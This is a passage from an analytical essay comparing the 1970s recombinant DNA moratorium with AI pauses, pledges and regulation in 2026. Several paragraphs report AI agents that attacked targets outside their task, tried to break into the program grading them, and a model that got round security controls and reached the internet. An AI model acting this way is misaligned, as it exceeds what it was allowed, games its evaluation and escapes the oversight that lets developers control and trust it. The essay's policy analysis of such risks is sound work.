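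She also asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. If the organisms give people a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay its destruction by about a month. Similarly, an AI company's safeguards help a great deal by making incidents rarer while each one is minor, but much less once a single incident could be irreversible.

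Grace could not tell whether the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field if it had merely looked dangerous. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and they tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. Robert Pollack, who raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

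Grace's description of AI is now partly out of date. The heads of leading AI companies are calling for slower development and talking about dangers that may be only months away. In both respects, AI in 2026 is closer to recombinant DNA in 1975 than it was when she wrote. AI developers have also had accidents to learn from, while the biologists had few.

### Which of the incentives carry over

P1, the premise that developers gain by being first, holds more strongly in AI because more money is at stake, and it arrived earlier relative to the rules. Genentech was only two months old when NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, whereas Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI when Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November 2026. Most of the biologists who wrote the first strict rules stood to lose little money from them. Anyone who writes rules for AI has to deal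 with companies whose investors, suppliers and staff are already counting on growth.

Berg later thought that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA research. According to Grace, he advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. It is too late for that in AI because companies are already developing it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats company involvement as the key difference between the fields, since many of the biologists worked together across universities and most AI developers work for private companies.

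Private ownership does not always make developers careless. Grace reports that companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most university laboratories, because they had strong reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. NIH had no authority to check companies' compliance, so her claim is hard to verify.

P2, the premise that much of the harm is external, applies to AI almost unchanged. P3, the premise that hazards stay uncertain until somebody does the work, needs more revision. The accidents that biologists feared in the 1970s never happened. Bacteria did escape, as at Biogen in 1982, but as far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill. In 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) reached real outside systems without the owners' consent.

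The most serious case involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

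Developers now know that agents can go far beyond their instructions on real networks, but not how much damage more capable agents would do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He competes with OpenAI and wants new rules, so his forecast needs independent support. The evidence for the incident does not depend on him, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated it separately.

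These incidents should make supervision easier to justify than it was in the 1970s, when American officials had no recognised hazard to point to.

The premise that rule-writers share the developers' interests is only partly true of AI. AI companies write their own safety policies and lobby over new laws. But some of their leaders say they want a regulator with the power to refuse permission, which most of the biologists at Asilomar hoped to avoid.

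### What offset the incentives in genetics

As the main funder, NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. Grace thinks this was plausibly quite important, although laboratories had already observed the moratorium without that threat. No public body funds frontier AI on that scale, so none can enforce guidelines in the same way.

Suppliers helped too. One told buyers not to use its restriction enzymes in the deferred experiments. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a chip maker that refused to supply reckless developers. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models, and the Chinese edition of a Ukrainian news site reports that its head, Jensen Huang, does not agree that the industry should slow down (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*).

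The size of the field is more encouraging. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who said little about AI but suspected that biologists could agree in 1975 partly because there were so few of them. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI models, so a meeting like Asilomar could include all of them and still be fairly small.

University biologists could agree to stop, but a court might treat a similar agreement between competing AI companies as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, UA.News reports. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

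### The pauses of 2026 and the moratorium of 1974

In 2023 more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. No AI developer paused, and Musk started his own AI company. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

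He published that argument in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI paused part of its training for a fortnight. He asked companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the governments of those countries to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

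Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* had less direct force than the Berg letter, whose signers ran laboratories and could stop their own experiments. An engineer at an AI company cannot halt a training run, though she can argue with her employer or resign.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models later in September, after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it had launched GPT-6.2 by mid-November.

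On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. Amodei admits that continuing smaller experiments will make up some of the lost time, and says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

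| | Moratorium, 1974 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Laboratories in many countries | One company | One company |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Why | Hazards that nobody had observed | A model had evaded its safeguards | To meet a higher standard, with no incident behind it, according to Amodei |
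| Who decided when to resume | An international conference | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Unlike the laboratories that stopped together in 1974, a company that pauses alone can fall behind, so its restraint is in one way more impressive. It is also more fragile, because the company can end the pause whenever the disadvantage becomes uncomfortable. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half the lead over a rival three months behind, but only a small part of the year or two that he thinks would make a great difference.

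Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. This does not show that the delay cost the company nothing, because a broker had recommended the shares that day and they had also joined a major share index.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to start with a longer wait, of about 60 to 90 days. Researchers could go on using the previous model in the meantime, so a wait costs less than its length suggests. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *T* days delays the research by

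*T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by about 2 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore barely slows research while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and slows it most when AI is speeding it up most. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

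OpenAI proposed something closer to Asilomar's principle of matching precautions to risk. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing.

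The company would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. The biologists of 1975 had a similar difficulty when they assigned containment levels more or less arbitrarily, but they agreed on one scale.

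### Who can stop an AI developer

Nobody outside a company can enforce the company's own pledge, so the pledge is not supervision. Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. NIH held public hearings before it relaxed its guidelines, but Anthropic could change its policy on its own. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for a pause. Nor would keeping the pledge have guaranteed one.

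On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies are to meet regularly and settle the standards among themselves, much as P4 would predict.

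The internal teams resemble the university committees on which NIH relied, except that NIH could withdraw a grant. The accord provides no comparable penalty.

Embedded evaluators could remedy one of NIH's worst weaknesses, its dependence on laboratories to report their own mistakes. An outsider working in Goodman's laboratory in San Francisco would probably have heard about the uncertified plasmid months before *Science* reported it. But evaluators who can only watch and report provide supervision only if someone else can act on their reports.

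In the United States, the states have regulated AI development more than the federal government has. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Like the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, these laws apply no matter who pays for the work, but neither requires developers to get permission before training a model.

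The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and tell a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers apply to models on sale in Europe, so they give officials much less control over a model a company uses only for its own research in California.

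Amodei's proposed federal law would go further than any of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles that include risk assessment, independent testing and a limit on the pace of development. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and that a regulator could block the release of a dangerous model. This would effectively be a licensing system, and it would cover internal use, which rules on public launches do not.

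### Restraint, self-protection or needless delay

The companies present this record as evidence that their restraint works. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and no law required it to pause. Amodei describes how one company's caution can spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why, and he says they almost always become more interested in that practice. Altman's prompt promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But recruits can only reward practices they can see, and the only evidence of how often companies respond this way is Amodei's own testimony. OpenAI's pause also began after a model had escaped the company's controls, so it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to trouble than that it prevents it.

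A more suspicious reading is that companies are regulating themselves to keep the government away, as the scientists at Asilomar partly did. The voluntary accord fits this reading fairly well, but Amodei's essays do not, since he argues that only a law can make every company comply. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it wants shared standards but, according to UA.News, has not said what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that breaks those standards.

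Some critics make almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants regulation because the rules would burden its rivals. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small rivals, but he would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins.

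A dispute over whether federal law should override state law will test what the AI companies want. In 1977 Harvard lobbied for a federal law on recombinant DNA that would override stricter local rules. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise the part on overriding state rules. Amodei now says in an essay that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists support from here on will be better evidence of what the company wants than his essay.

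People who think the danger is small say that AI companies are delaying needlessly and repeating the mistake of 1975, when biologists restricted their own work for several years because of hazards that hardly existed. The journalist Reed Albergotti adds that slowing down suits the companies, since each new model costs far more than the last and investors would like to see a profit. He may be right about the motive, but a delay that saves money can still be useful. The comparison with 1975 fails on the most important point, because AI companies have already had to explain real accidents, whereas the biologists were guessing about ones that had never happened.

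### Whether caution would give China the lead

Politicians and companies often object that any delay helps China. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That year the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters argued that America would lose the race without it.

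Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a policy for national security. He doubts that a lead in AI can last and denies that rules usually slow innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, he argues, and investment tends to flow towards regulated markets. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He adds that a country that drops its safeguards may help its enemies, because they can soon copy what its companies build.

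In Cambridge, lenders wanted proof that the city had approved a biotechnology company, which supports part of Abiri's argument. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is reassuring but does not show that rules speed companies up. His argument also fits some rules better than others. Audits and incident reports may take very little of a developer's time, but a waiting period is meant to cause delay.

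Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He thinks halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks American companies have room to slow down because they are ahead of Chinese models, a lead he puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

Whether he is right depends on how American companies slow down. Suppose their lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace. A single six-week delay would cut the lead to about seven and a half months. A rule that permanently slowed American progress by a tenth would erase the lead in seven and a half years, and one that halved progress would erase it in 18 months. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. American companies can therefore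 accept occasional pauses and modest rules without an agreement with China, but probably not a long and drastic slowdown.

For that reason Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. China has an obvious reason to resent the restrictions, and each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
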